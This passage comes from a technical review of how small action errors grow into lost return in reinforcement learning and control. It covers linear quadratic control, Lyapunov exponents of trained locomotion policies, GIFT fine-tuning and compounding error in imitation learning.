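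As the task gets longer, the loss grows faster on the ledge than in the passage. At an error rate of 0.0001, going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the loss in the passage from 0.02 to 0.2, a factor of 10. On the ledge the loss rises from 0.5 to 48, a factor of 96. The loss on the ledge can't keep growing quadratically, because the agent can only fall once. At an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the estimate $eH^2/2$ is 500, while the true loss is 368.

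### Small errors in continuous actions

Counting mistakes makes little sense for a motor that is always slightly off, because every action is then wrong, $e$ is 1, and the quadratic bound is uninformative. For such a motor, we need to know how the harm from an error depends on its size.

Suppose the policy always chooses the best action $a^*$, this action lies inside the allowed range, and $Q$ is smooth around it. The slope of $Q$ with respect to the action must then be zero, because otherwise a small move uphill would give a better action. For a single action dimension, a Taylor expansion leaves

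$$Q(s,a^*+\delta) \approx Q(s,a^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\delta^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ measures how sharply $Q$ curves. An error of size $d$ therefore costs about $\kappa d^2/2$, and an error a tenth as large costs a hundredth as much. With $\kappa = 2$, errors of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps cost about 10 in total, while errors of 0.01 cost about 0.1.

Linear quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering, makes this exact. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the controller tries to minimise a cost that is quadratic in both. The best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix $K_*$ to get the action. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use a known formula for the extra average cost per step of any other stabilising matrix $K$:

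$$J(K) - J(K_*) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_K\,(K-K_*)^\top M\,(K-K_*)\big).$$

This is the performance-difference identity for costs, and it has no first-order term. $K-K_*$ gives the action error in each state, $M$ is the curvature of the long-run cost with respect to the action, and $\Sigma_K$ describes how widely the state varies under the altered controller.

In a one-dimensional example, the state follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, where the noise $w_t$ has variance 1, and the cost per step is $x_t^2 + u_t^2$. The best controller is $u = -0.618x$, its average cost is 1.618, and $M$ is 2.618. A motor error of size $d$ at every step adds $2.618d^2$ to the average cost. For $d = 0.1$ that is 0.026, less than 2% of the total. The increase is the same whether the error's sign changes at random or stays the same, because the controller keeps correcting the drift that a constant error causes.

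An error in the controller itself is more dangerous. If its correction is too weak by 0.1 per unit of displacement, the extra cost is 0.034. If it is too weak by 0.6, the extra cost is 26, rather than the 1.2 that quadratic growth would give, because the weaker controller lets the state wander much farther and $\Sigma_K$ grows. With an error of 0.618, the controller makes no corrections, and the cost grows without limit.

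Mania and colleagues prove that a controller designed from a model with a small enough error $\varepsilon$ loses at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Their bound also contains the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. That factor is about 1.2 in the example above and about 50 when $\rho$ is 0.99. For a controller designed to tolerate model errors, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which is worse for tiny errors, but it holds for larger errors too.

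Similar behaviour occurs in some nonlinear systems. Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, trained policies for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Errors in estimated values usually shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ data points, so a loss proportional to the error would too. Between about 127,000 and 442,000 data points, the loss shrank almost exactly like $1/n$, as expected if it depends on the square of the error. Their proof assumes that a small change in the policy causes at most a proportional change in later states. Even then, the bound on the loss has the form $cH^3\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the length of the task and $\varepsilon$ is the error, so the loss can still be large over a long task.

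### Where the second-order argument fails

Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal. If $Q$ has a slope $g$ at the chosen action, an adversary can shift the action downhill and reduce $Q$ by about $|g|d$. For small enough $d$, this linear loss exceeds the quadratic term. With a slope of 0.1 and $\kappa = 2$, for example, the linear loss is larger for every error below 0.1. Independent noise with zero mean is less harmful because uphill and downhill shifts cancel on average, leaving only the curvature term. A policy that looks insensitive in a test with random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to a constant offset.

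The best action may also be at a limit. A car that needs full throttle would do better with even more, so $Q$ still slopes upward at the limit, and a small loss of power lowers $Q$ roughly in proportion to its size. The direction of the error matters too. Duan and Wainwright consider actions confined to a disc, which could describe a thruster that can point anywhere but has a maximum force. If only the force towards the target counts, reducing thrust by 5% loses 5% of that force, whereas pointing 5 degrees off loses only 0.4%.

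Unstable dynamics can make $\kappa$ very large. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps, and a loss proportional to its square is nearly 14,000 times as large. The loss is still second-order for sufficiently small errors, but keeping errors that small may require more precision than any real motor has. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors in copying an expert can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous, even in some systems that are stable on their own.

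Finally, $Q$ can be discontinuous. Suppose a robot falls off a ledge if a single action is off by more than 0.3 towards the edge, and smaller errors have no effect. At the chosen action, the slope and curvature of $Q$ are both zero, so the Taylor expansion predicts no loss. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the chance of a fall is 0.13% per step, and the robot survives 1,000 steps only 26% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.075 raises the chance of surviving 1,000 steps to 97%. Here the loss depends on how often the noise crosses the threshold, so it is not proportional to $d$ or $d^2$.

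### Critical states and action gaps

Few real routes run along a ledge from start to finish. A 1,000-step route might begin with 10 steps on a ledge and continue through the wide hall. At an error rate of 0.001, its expected loss is about 9.9 steps, about the same as in a 1,000-step passage where every mistake loses 10 steps. On the route with the ledge, 99% of runs lose nothing and 1% lose almost all 1,000 steps. In the passage, about 63% of runs include at least one mistake, and most of those lose 10 or 20 steps. An adversary that may change only one action can cause a loss of all 1,000 steps on the route with the ledge, but only 10 in the passage.

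The average loss per mistake is the same on both routes, so a designer can't see from it that all of the sensitivity on one route is in 10 of its 1,000 states. Slowing down or adding a railing in those states would make sense, but better motors for the other 990 wouldn't help.

Liang and colleagues identify such critical states by the gap between the best and worst action:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

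In Pong, the gap was large when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and small when the choice of move hardly affected the later score. Training then used $w(s)$ as a weight to smooth the network most where a bad action would do the most harm. On HalfCheetah, agents trained with the weight withstood attacks better than agents trained without it, which suggests that sensitivity is uneven in continuous tasks too.

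The relevant gap depends on the perturbation. For the cart two moves from its goal, an adversary that can replace the action can cause a loss of 19, while a uniformly random replacement causes an average loss of 6.6. Any change from the best action loses at least 0.9, the gap between the best action and the second best. Continuous actions usually have no such minimum because, as Duan and Wainwright note, some actions are almost as good as the best one. The gap over the whole range of actions can also exaggerate the danger. If a motor errs by at most 0.1, the chosen action should be compared with the worst action within 0.1 of it.

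A hazard's weight also depends on when it occurs. If the 10-step ledge comes at the end of the route, the expected loss drops from 9.9 to 0.055, because an agent that falls has little reward left to lose. The chance of a fall is still 1%, and a real robot would break just as badly. Unless the designer adds a penalty for falling, both the return and $w(s)$ understate hazards near the end of a task.

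An average can also miss a critical state if the undisturbed agent never goes there. Suppose the agent walks one step away from the edge for all 1,000 steps. One mistake takes it harmlessly to the edge, and its next action brings it back, but a second mistake in a row makes it fall. At an error rate of 0.01, the agent now survives about 91% of the time, compared with 0.004% on the original ledge. But an adversary that acts at every step makes it fall in two steps. A tester who changes one action at a time during ordinary runs would find no loss anywhere. In the identity, the whole loss comes from the second mistake, which happens in a state that only the perturbed agent reaches. Kakade and Langford warn of the same problem in training, where advantages that are small on average over the states a policy usually visits can still be large in the states it seldom visits.

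## How the dynamics amplify or damp a small deviation

A slightly wrong action leaves the agent in a slightly wrong state. The deviation may then fade within a few steps or grow until the agent is in a very different state, depending on the environment's dynamics and how the policy reacts.

### A single error in a linear system

A system with one state variable $x$ and one action $u$ is enough to show both outcomes:

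$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t .$$

Here $a$ is a fixed number, not an action. Suppose the commands are fixed in advance and the motor adds an error of 0.01 to one of them. The next state is then off by 0.01, and every later step multiplies this deviation by $a$.

| $a$ | Deviation 50 steps later | Deviation if the motor errs by 0.01 at each of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
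| 1.1 | 1.2 | 11.6 |

With $a = 1.1$ the deviation doubles about every seven steps, so a motor twice as precise delays reaching a given deviation by only about seven steps. With $a = 0.9$, even a motor that always errs in the same direction can't push the system more than 0.1 off course.

A system runs in open loop when its commands are fixed in advance, and in closed loop when they respond to the state. If the policy responds with $u_t = -k x_t$, each step multiplies a deviation by $a-k$. With $a = 1.1$ and $k = 0.3$ the factor is 0.8, and an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0000001 in 50 steps, so feedback has stabilised an unstable system. Feedback can also destabilise a system that would settle without it. With $a = 0.9$ and $k = 2$ the factor is −1.1, so each correction overshoots, leaving the system 10% further out on the other side, and the swings keep growing.

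### The closed-loop Jacobian

Most systems are not linear, but for small deviations a derivative plays the role of $a-k$. Let the next state be $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ and let a deterministic policy choose $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, write the derivative of the whole loop as

$$D_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s} .$$

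The term $\partial f/\partial s$ describes how the dynamics change a deviation when the actions stay fixed. The product is the effect of the policy's reaction, applied through the motors. In the linear example, the two terms are $a$ and $-k$. With several state variables, they are matrices of derivatives (Jacobians).

An action error $\delta$ at step 0 changes the next state by $e_1 = (\partial f/\partial a)\,\delta$, and after that the loop multiplies it step by step:

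$$e_t = D_{t-1} D_{t-2} \cdots D_1 \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\delta .$$

Most studies of this kind of growth perturb the state rather than the action. Their results still matter here because, as the formula shows, an action error becomes a state error one step later and then propagates through the loop like any other state error.

Action and state perturbations are not quite interchangeable. A simulated walker in a standard benchmark has 18 state variables but only six leg joints, so a single wrong action can displace the state in at most six independent directions, while a state perturbation can displace it in all 18. If the action error has only a small component in the direction that grows fastest, the growth takes longer to show. If the error has no component in that direction, a test that perturbs states overestimates the danger.

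The factor $\partial f/\partial a$ also depends on how the robot is built. In many robots the policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a controller pulls the joint towards it like a damped spring. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) derives the error dynamics of such a joint. A stiffer spring pulls the joint back harder after a disturbance, but it also passes on errors in the target more strongly. If the target is wrong by a constant amount, the joint comes to rest wrong by that same amount, regardless of the stiffness.

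### Lyapunov exponents

In a nonlinear system $D_t$ changes from state to state, so a deviation may grow at one step and shrink at the next. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate over a long run:

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{|e_0|\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|e_t|}{|e_0|} .$$

A deviation then grows roughly like $e^{\lambda_1 t}$. In the open-loop linear example, the exponent is $\ln a$, which is 0.095 for $a = 1.1$ and −0.105 for $a = 0.9$.

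A system with $n$ state variables has $n$ exponents. Imagine a tiny ball of starting states that the dynamics stretch into an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis, and their sum is the growth rate of the volume. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify systems by two signs:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Type | What happens to nearby trajectories |
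|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | They converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | They separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | They separate exponentially without such a bound |

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate until they are as far apart as the region containing them allows, then fold back among each other. Although the system is deterministic, nobody can predict its state far ahead from an approximate measurement.

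The signs of the exponents and of their sum are a rule of thumb for identifying chaos. A damped pole balanced exactly upright has one positive exponent and a negative sum, but it isn't chaotic, because after a nudge it swings down and comes to rest. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) notes that unstable equilibria can have positive exponents without chaos.

A long-run average can also hide a dangerous stretch. Suppose a loop shrinks deviations by 20% per step for 90 steps and then enlarges them by 50% per step during 10 steps along a ledge. Its average exponent over the route is −0.16, which counts as stable, but a deviation of 0.01 at the start of the ledge grows to 0.58 by the end.

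### Exponents of trained policies

Young and Pugeault measured the exponents of trained policies in seven simulated tasks: steering a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. They trained policies with three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, three times each. For comparison, they used a controller that takes no action.

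From each starting state, they set up one perturbed copy per state dimension at a distance of $10^{-4}$ and followed the copies for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they rescaled the copies' differences from the unperturbed trajectory to keep them small, and made these differences perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all soon line up with the fastest-growing direction. They averaged the results over 20 starting states.

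The passive controller's largest exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents in the point-mass and pole tasks, where the policy is rewarded for holding a fixed position. Dreamer V3's exponents in those tasks were slightly positive (0.015 to 0.033) because its policies kept circling in a small region of high reward instead of settling. In the three walker tasks and the cheetah task, all three algorithms produced chaos. Dreamer V3's exponent for walking was 0.161. At that rate, a difference of $10^{-4}$ grows to about 1 after 57 steps. In one SAC example, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the rewards diverge after about 50 steps.

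Young and Pugeault conclude from the zero baseline that the trained policies influence the stability of these systems. They are right, but the baseline does not show that the neural networks are at fault. A passive walker presumably collapses and lies on the ground, where nothing amplifies a small difference, while a walking one has to hold up a body that would otherwise fall over. It would be fairer to compare the policies with another controller that also makes the walker walk.

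### When the return stops being smooth

The quadratic growth of losses described earlier relies on a smooth action value. Wang and colleagues showed that strong enough instability can destroy this smoothness. They compare the growth of the deviation to the discount factor.

If two runs start a small distance $\delta$ apart, the gap at step $t$ is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Discounting weights the resulting difference in reward by $\gamma^t$, so each step's contribution to the difference in return is about $\gamma e^{\lambda}$ times the previous step's.

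If $\lambda < -\ln\gamma$, this factor is below 1 and the contributions shrink. Their sum is at most proportional to $\delta$, which makes the return Lipschitz continuous. If $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$, the contributions grow until the runs are fully separated, at about step $T = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$. All rewards after that may differ, and the discounted weight of those rewards is

$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\delta^{\alpha}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} .$$

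A function is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$ if changing its input by $\delta$ changes its output by at most a constant times $\delta^\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the function can be so jagged that it has no well-defined slope. Wang and colleagues prove the $\delta^\alpha$ bound for changes in the starting state and in the policy's parameters.

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) reports a measured exponent of 0.1918 for a humanoid robot trained to walk with SAC. The discount factor was 0.99, so the threshold is $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01005$ and $\alpha = 0.01005/0.1918 \approx 0.05$. Two runs that start $10^{-4}$ apart separate fully after about 48 steps, when 62% of the discounted weight remains. If they start $10^{-8}$ apart, they separate after about 96 steps, when 38% remains. For only 10% to remain, they would have to start about $10^{-19}$ apart, which is far below the precision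 of any sensor or motor.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the change in return. If every state has the same cost, for instance, the return stays the same even when trajectories diverge. But Wang and colleagues give an example in which the return is as sensitive as the bound allows. A single state variable grows by a factor of $\theta > 1$ per step until it reaches a limit of 1, and the cost of each step is the variable's absolute value. With $\theta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, starting at 0 gives a total discounted cost of 0, starting at 0.01 gives 68, and starting at 0.0001 still gives 42. If the cost grew quadratically with the initial deviation, making the deviation 100 times smaller would make the cost 10,000 times smaller.

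The loss of smoothness occurs only with an infinite horizon. If the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable, the return has a slope everywhere, though the slope can be so steep that it is useless for predicting the effect of any error of realistic size.

Wang and colleagues changed the weights of small neural-network policies in tiny steps and plotted the return. The curve was smooth for a single pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9. The return gets rougher when a higher discount factor makes the agent look further ahead. For the one-legged Hopper, the curve was almost straight at a discount factor of 0.8, uneven at 0.9, and had no recognisable slope at 0.99.

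These policies had random weights, so the plots don't show whether training ends in such regions. The 2024 exponents suggest that it often does, since Dreamer V3 also used a discount of 0.99 and its exponents exceeded the 0.010 threshold in all seven tasks.

Training also suffers, because a gradient that passes back through the predicted steps contains the same product of Jacobians. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, found that such gradients become huge and point in essentially random directions, a problem they named "the curse of chaos". Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that a small update to the policy can change its return faster than the value estimates can adjust. When they updated the value network more often, a basic policy-gradient algorithm did as well as PPO or better.

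### Training for smaller exponents

In their 2024 paper, Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the chaos. Dreamer V3 trains its policy on trajectories predicted by a learned model of the environment. The model is random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ slightly. Young and Pugeault had it predict three trajectories from each state and added their variance, summed over the predicted steps, to the loss that the policy minimises. This penalises the policy for going where small differences grow.

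| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, regularised | Return, standard | Return, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

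The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative in only one. Young and Pugeault then added Gaussian noise to every observation in the six tasks other than the point mass. The regularised policies scored higher than the standard ones in four of these tasks and about the same in the other two.

The improvements under noise don't match the changes in the exponents. The standing walker's exponent fell by far the most of the six tasks, but its return under noise hardly changed. The swing-up task improved under noise although its exponent had risen. Penalising the spread of imagined futures may therefore help for reasons the exponent doesn't capture, such as keeping the policy in regions the model predicts well.

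*GIFT* (Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning) works with any algorithm and starts from a trained policy. Young and Pugeault suspected that chaos arises partly because the reward does not constrain much of the state. The reward for humanoid walking depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so it does not reward the policy for correcting deviations in an arm.

Their remedy has three stages:

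1. Train a policy on the task as usual.
2. Run it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keep the run with the highest return as a reference.
3. Continue training with a new reward for following the reference. At each step, find the reference observation nearest to the current one and take its successor as the target.

If the agent's next observation is at distance $d$ from the target, it receives

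$$\hat r = \frac{1}{(\kappa d)^2 + 1}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{17/3} .$$

The reward is 1 at the target, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. It covers every observed variable, including those for the arms. The original task reward is no longer used.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker, walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
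| Walker, run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

The table gives the largest exponents. For SAC in humanoid walking, fine-tuning reduced the exponent from 0.1918 to 0.0034. Over 50 steps, the old rate multiplies a deviation by about 15,000 and the new one by 1.2. The new exponent is below the threshold of 0.010, so the bound on the return is proportional again. The average return rose slightly, from 920 to 940. The fine-tuned humanoid still walks, so this comparison shows, as the passive baseline could not, that walking does not require the original level of chaos and that most of it came from the policy SAC had found.

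In Young and Pugeault's measurements, the exponents for PPO fell by at most about a factor of three, although they write that the exponents fell by about a factor of ten for both algorithms. In walker walking, PPO's exponent rose, though by less than the measurement uncertainty. PPO's returns also fell, from 961 to 904 in walker walking, from 84 to 13 in humanoid standing, and from 28 to 4 in humanoid walking.

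PPO's low returns, out of a possible 1,000, show that it had not learned the humanoid tasks, so the reference run followed a failing policy. PPO's exponents were also low before the fine-tuning, probably because a humanoid on the floor, like the passive walker, amplifies deviations very little. A small exponent is therefore a sign of a good policy only if the return is also high.

Young and Pugeault expect the method to work less well when the agent starts far from the reference, when the reference passes through a hard-to-control region, or when the observations omit part of the state. They measured exponents and undisturbed returns but did not test the fine-tuned policies with noisy actions or sensors.

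### From chaos to danger

An exponent measures how fast trajectories separate, but the return an agent loses depends on where those trajectories go. For example, two walkers half a stride apart have very different joint angles but may earn the same reward. Dreamer V3's standing walker had the largest exponent in the 2024 tests and still earned 973 out of 1,000.

Young and Pugeault therefore also computed an exponent for the rewards alone. It was negative in the point-mass and pole tasks and positive in the walker and cheetah tasks, so in the last two the rewards diverge as well. But this exponent, too, measures only how fast the difference grows. If rewards can differ by at most 0.02, the difference can grow exponentially until it reaches that limit, and the agent still loses almost no reward.

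The harm is serious when some of the diverging trajectories end in failure. Young and Pugeault shifted one walker's starting state in a fixed direction by varying amounts. Most runs scored well, but some scored far lower after shifts of nearly the same size. In the *GIFT* experiments, they attribute the lower returns of the ordinary humanoid policies to falls that the unstable dynamics often caused. Chaos made it impossible to tell in advance which runs would fail.

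A stable loop isn't necessarily safe, because the path it converges to may run right beside a ledge.

Shah and Tiomkin distinguish open-loop exponents, which measure how deviations grow without feedback, from closed-loop exponents, which include the policy's reactions. A positive open-loop exponent is not in itself a bad sign. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with no task reward, only a reward for being in states where small deviations would grow fastest if the policy stopped reacting. In four systems, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid-like figure, the agents swung themselves up and stayed upright, reaching 98% to 99% of the maximum height. With an added reward for forward speed, a simulated walker learned to run upright and scored 0.60 on the usual hand-designed measure, while a walker trained with the speed reward alone scooted along the ground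 and scored 0.10.

An upright body is unstable, which is useful because it can set off in any direction with little effort. Safety depends on whether the policy's feedback suppresses small deviations. The reward in these experiments did not guarantee that by itself. Some agents collected it by spinning their joints freely or thrashing about, so Shah and colleagues had to add damping to the joints to prevent this.

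Shah and Tiomkin prove that optimal feedback never makes the sum of the positive exponents larger than it is in open loop. They add that this result need not hold for a policy computed by a neural network. Such a policy can increase the sum, like the overcorrecting controller in the linear example.

### Injecting the error into an action

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) directly perturbed the actions of policies that had learned from demonstrations, across twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. Such policies often plan a "chunk" of several actions and carry it out before taking a new observation, which is safe only if the dynamics damp small errors during the chunk.

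At each tested state, Goyal added a random error, about as large as the policy's typical prediction error, to the movement part of one action. The robot either carried out the remaining actions unchanged or replanned at every step. When it replanned, the disturbed and undisturbed runs used the same random draws, so only the injected error could make them diverge. Goyal took the slope of the logarithm of the gap between the two runs, usually over 24 steps, as the local growth rate.

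In most states, the rate at which an error grew or shrank was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than clear decay, which was rare. In open loop, the median growth rate was 0.009 per step for moving a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut onto a peg, enough to enlarge an error by factors of 1.2 and 1.5 over 24 steps. These rates are much lower than those of the chaotic walkers, which have to balance, unlike an arm on a fixed base.

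Replanning seldom turned growth into clear decay, presumably because the demonstrations rarely covered the displaced states. Goyal also found that most of the growth comes early, so a measurement over a few steps can greatly overstate growth over a longer run. A Lyapunov exponent, by contrast, averages over so many steps that a brief burst of growth disappears in it, though that burst may be what matters for a robot near a hazard.

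### Returns as distributions

If a walker falls in 5% of its runs, a tiny change at the start of one run may decide whether the walker falls in that run, but the overall rate may hardly change. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) builds on this idea. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of the return, $Z(s,a)$, while ordinary methods estimate only its average.

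They measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance by which probability has to move to turn one into the other. Under their assumptions,

$$W_1\big(Z(s_1,a),\,Z(s_2,a)\big) \le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,\|s_1-s_2\| .$$

$K_R$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state, and $K_P$ limits how fast the distribution of next states changes. The bound requires $\gamma K_P < 1$. The matching bound for single runs contains $K_f$, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the gap between two states. This bound grows exponentially with the length of the run if $\gamma K_f > 1$.

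The result therefore depends on $K_P$ being well below $K_f$. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the two are equal in a deterministic environment, where the advantage vanishes. They argue that real tasks contain enough noise to lower $K_P$, but not every kind of noise does this. If two next states are 0.2 apart, adding the same random noise to both leaves their distributions 0.2 apart, because one is a shifted copy of the other. Noise lowers $K_P$ only if it brings the average next states closer together, for instance by spreading the agent over a region where the dynamics stretch some gaps and fold others back.

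When the condition holds, the average return is also smooth, so ordinary methods have a smooth target too. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute the benefit to training, where errors in the distribution vary less from state to state than errors in a single number.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared DQN with QRDQN, its distributional counterpart, on four chaotic tasks. In two of them, the logistic and Ikeda maps, the agent can stabilise the system at a fixed point. QRDQN had little or no consistent advantage there, because returns vary little once the system is stable. In the other two, the agent is a weak swimmer in a chaotic current it cannot stabilise, and QRDQN's advantage was clearer. PPO, which is not distributional, matched or beat both on every task except the logistic map and needed about a fifth of the training time. They attribute this to PPO's randomised actions, which smooth the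 jagged return surface by averaging over many nearby trajectories.

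## Errors a learned policy makes by itself

Goyal injected an error to see how it grew, but a learned policy also makes errors by itself, because no neural network reproduces the ideal action exactly. Each small error puts the agent in a slightly different state, and that state determines the next error.

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that the network is supposed to reproduce, such as a human expert's, and $\hat\pi$ the policy it has learned. Running $\hat\pi$ is the same as running $\pi^*$ with the action perturbation

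$$\delta_t = \hat\pi(s_t) - \pi^*(s_t).$$

Unlike independent motor noise, a learned policy's error depends on the state, so it can change how the whole control loop reacts to a deviation. Suppose that under the expert's control a deviation $x$ from the path shrinks by 5% per step. The learned policy makes no error on the path itself, but its correction is too weak by 0.1 per unit of deviation, so the deviation grows by 5% per step instead. A deviation of 0.01 causes an initial action error of only 0.001, but it grows to 1.3 after 100 steps. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times that initial error, would keep the typical deviation at about 0.03 indefinitely if it were added to the expert's actions at every step.

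A test on the expert's own states would hardly notice this flaw, because the expert stays near $x = 0$.

### Exponential error in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues study this problem in imitation learning, where the ideal action is known. An expert provides $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. The learner sees the states and actions but doesn't know the dynamics, and it can't try out actions or ask the expert for more. Its training error is the difference between its actions and the expert's in the states the expert visits. Its execution error is how much worse it performs than the expert when it runs on its own.

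The dynamics are as forgiving as one could ask. If two runs start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$, then

$$\|x_{t+1}-x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1-x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u_k'\|,$$

with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. This is exponential stability: the effect of any difference in the start or the actions fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues require the condition to hold both without feedback and with the expert's feedback.

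They prove that there are problems of this kind in which a learner can reduce its training error to about $\varepsilon_n$, but every "simple" policy has, in the worst case, an execution error of at least

$$c\,\min\Big\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

A simple policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and its randomness, if any, is the same in every state. $L$ limits how fast the average action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how fast that rate changes. The bound doubles about every 14 steps until it reaches the cap. If $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, a task 100 steps longer needs about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound.

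The result holds for any training algorithm whose only data are the demonstrations, even if it is also given the cost function. It is consistent with the quadratic bound for imitation, which is uninformative when nearly every action is slightly wrong.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that no demonstration can distinguish. With one choice of the construction's free parameter, the state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, the actions are $u$ and $v$, and the next state is:

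| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ | Expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.2x + 0.3y + u$ | $-0.3x + 0.6y + v$ | $u = -1.2x - 0.3y,\ \ v = 0.3x$ |
| System B | $-0.95x + 0.3y + u$ | $0.6y + v$ | $u = 0.95x - 0.3y,\ \ v = 0$ |

Both systems settle to zero without any action, and both experts bring $x$ to zero in one step. If the demonstrations start with $x = 0$, the expert in each system plays $u = -0.3y$ and $v = 0$, $x$ stays at zero, and $y$ shrinks by 40% per step. The demonstrations are therefore identical in the two systems, and they contain no information about how to respond when $x$ is not zero.

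Near the origin, a smooth policy that copies them behaves like $u = ax - 0.3y$ for some number $a$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.2 + a$ in system A and by $a - 0.95$ in system B. Deviations shrink in A only if $a$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if $a$ is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of $a$ works for both systems. With the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, deviations grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

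Copying a good expert destabilises system A, even though the system is stable by itself. On its own, $x$ would grow by 20% per step, but it pushes $y$ down, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. The expert's $-0.3y$ term cancels that pull. This does not destabilise the system under the expert, because the expert also corrects $x$ directly. The learner has not seen that correction, so it copies only the cancellation.

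To move the learner away from $x = 0$, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of starting states, where the expert must compute a complicated function of the state to land exactly on zero. The learner can only estimate this function, so it misses zero by about $\varepsilon_n$, and this small deviation then grows.

Policies that aren't simple can avoid this problem. In a one-dimensional version, the next state is $\rho x + u$ or $-\rho x + u$, with $\rho > 1$, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between $u = \rho x$ and $u = -\rho x$ brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must cancel the $\pm\rho x$ term. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the result of an action.

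No such trick works in general if the system is unstable without feedback. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case that grows like $2^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a constant cap, for every policy, including those with memory or abrupt changes of action. The proof requires a state with at least $8\ln(2H)$ dimensions, which is 43 for a task of 100 steps.

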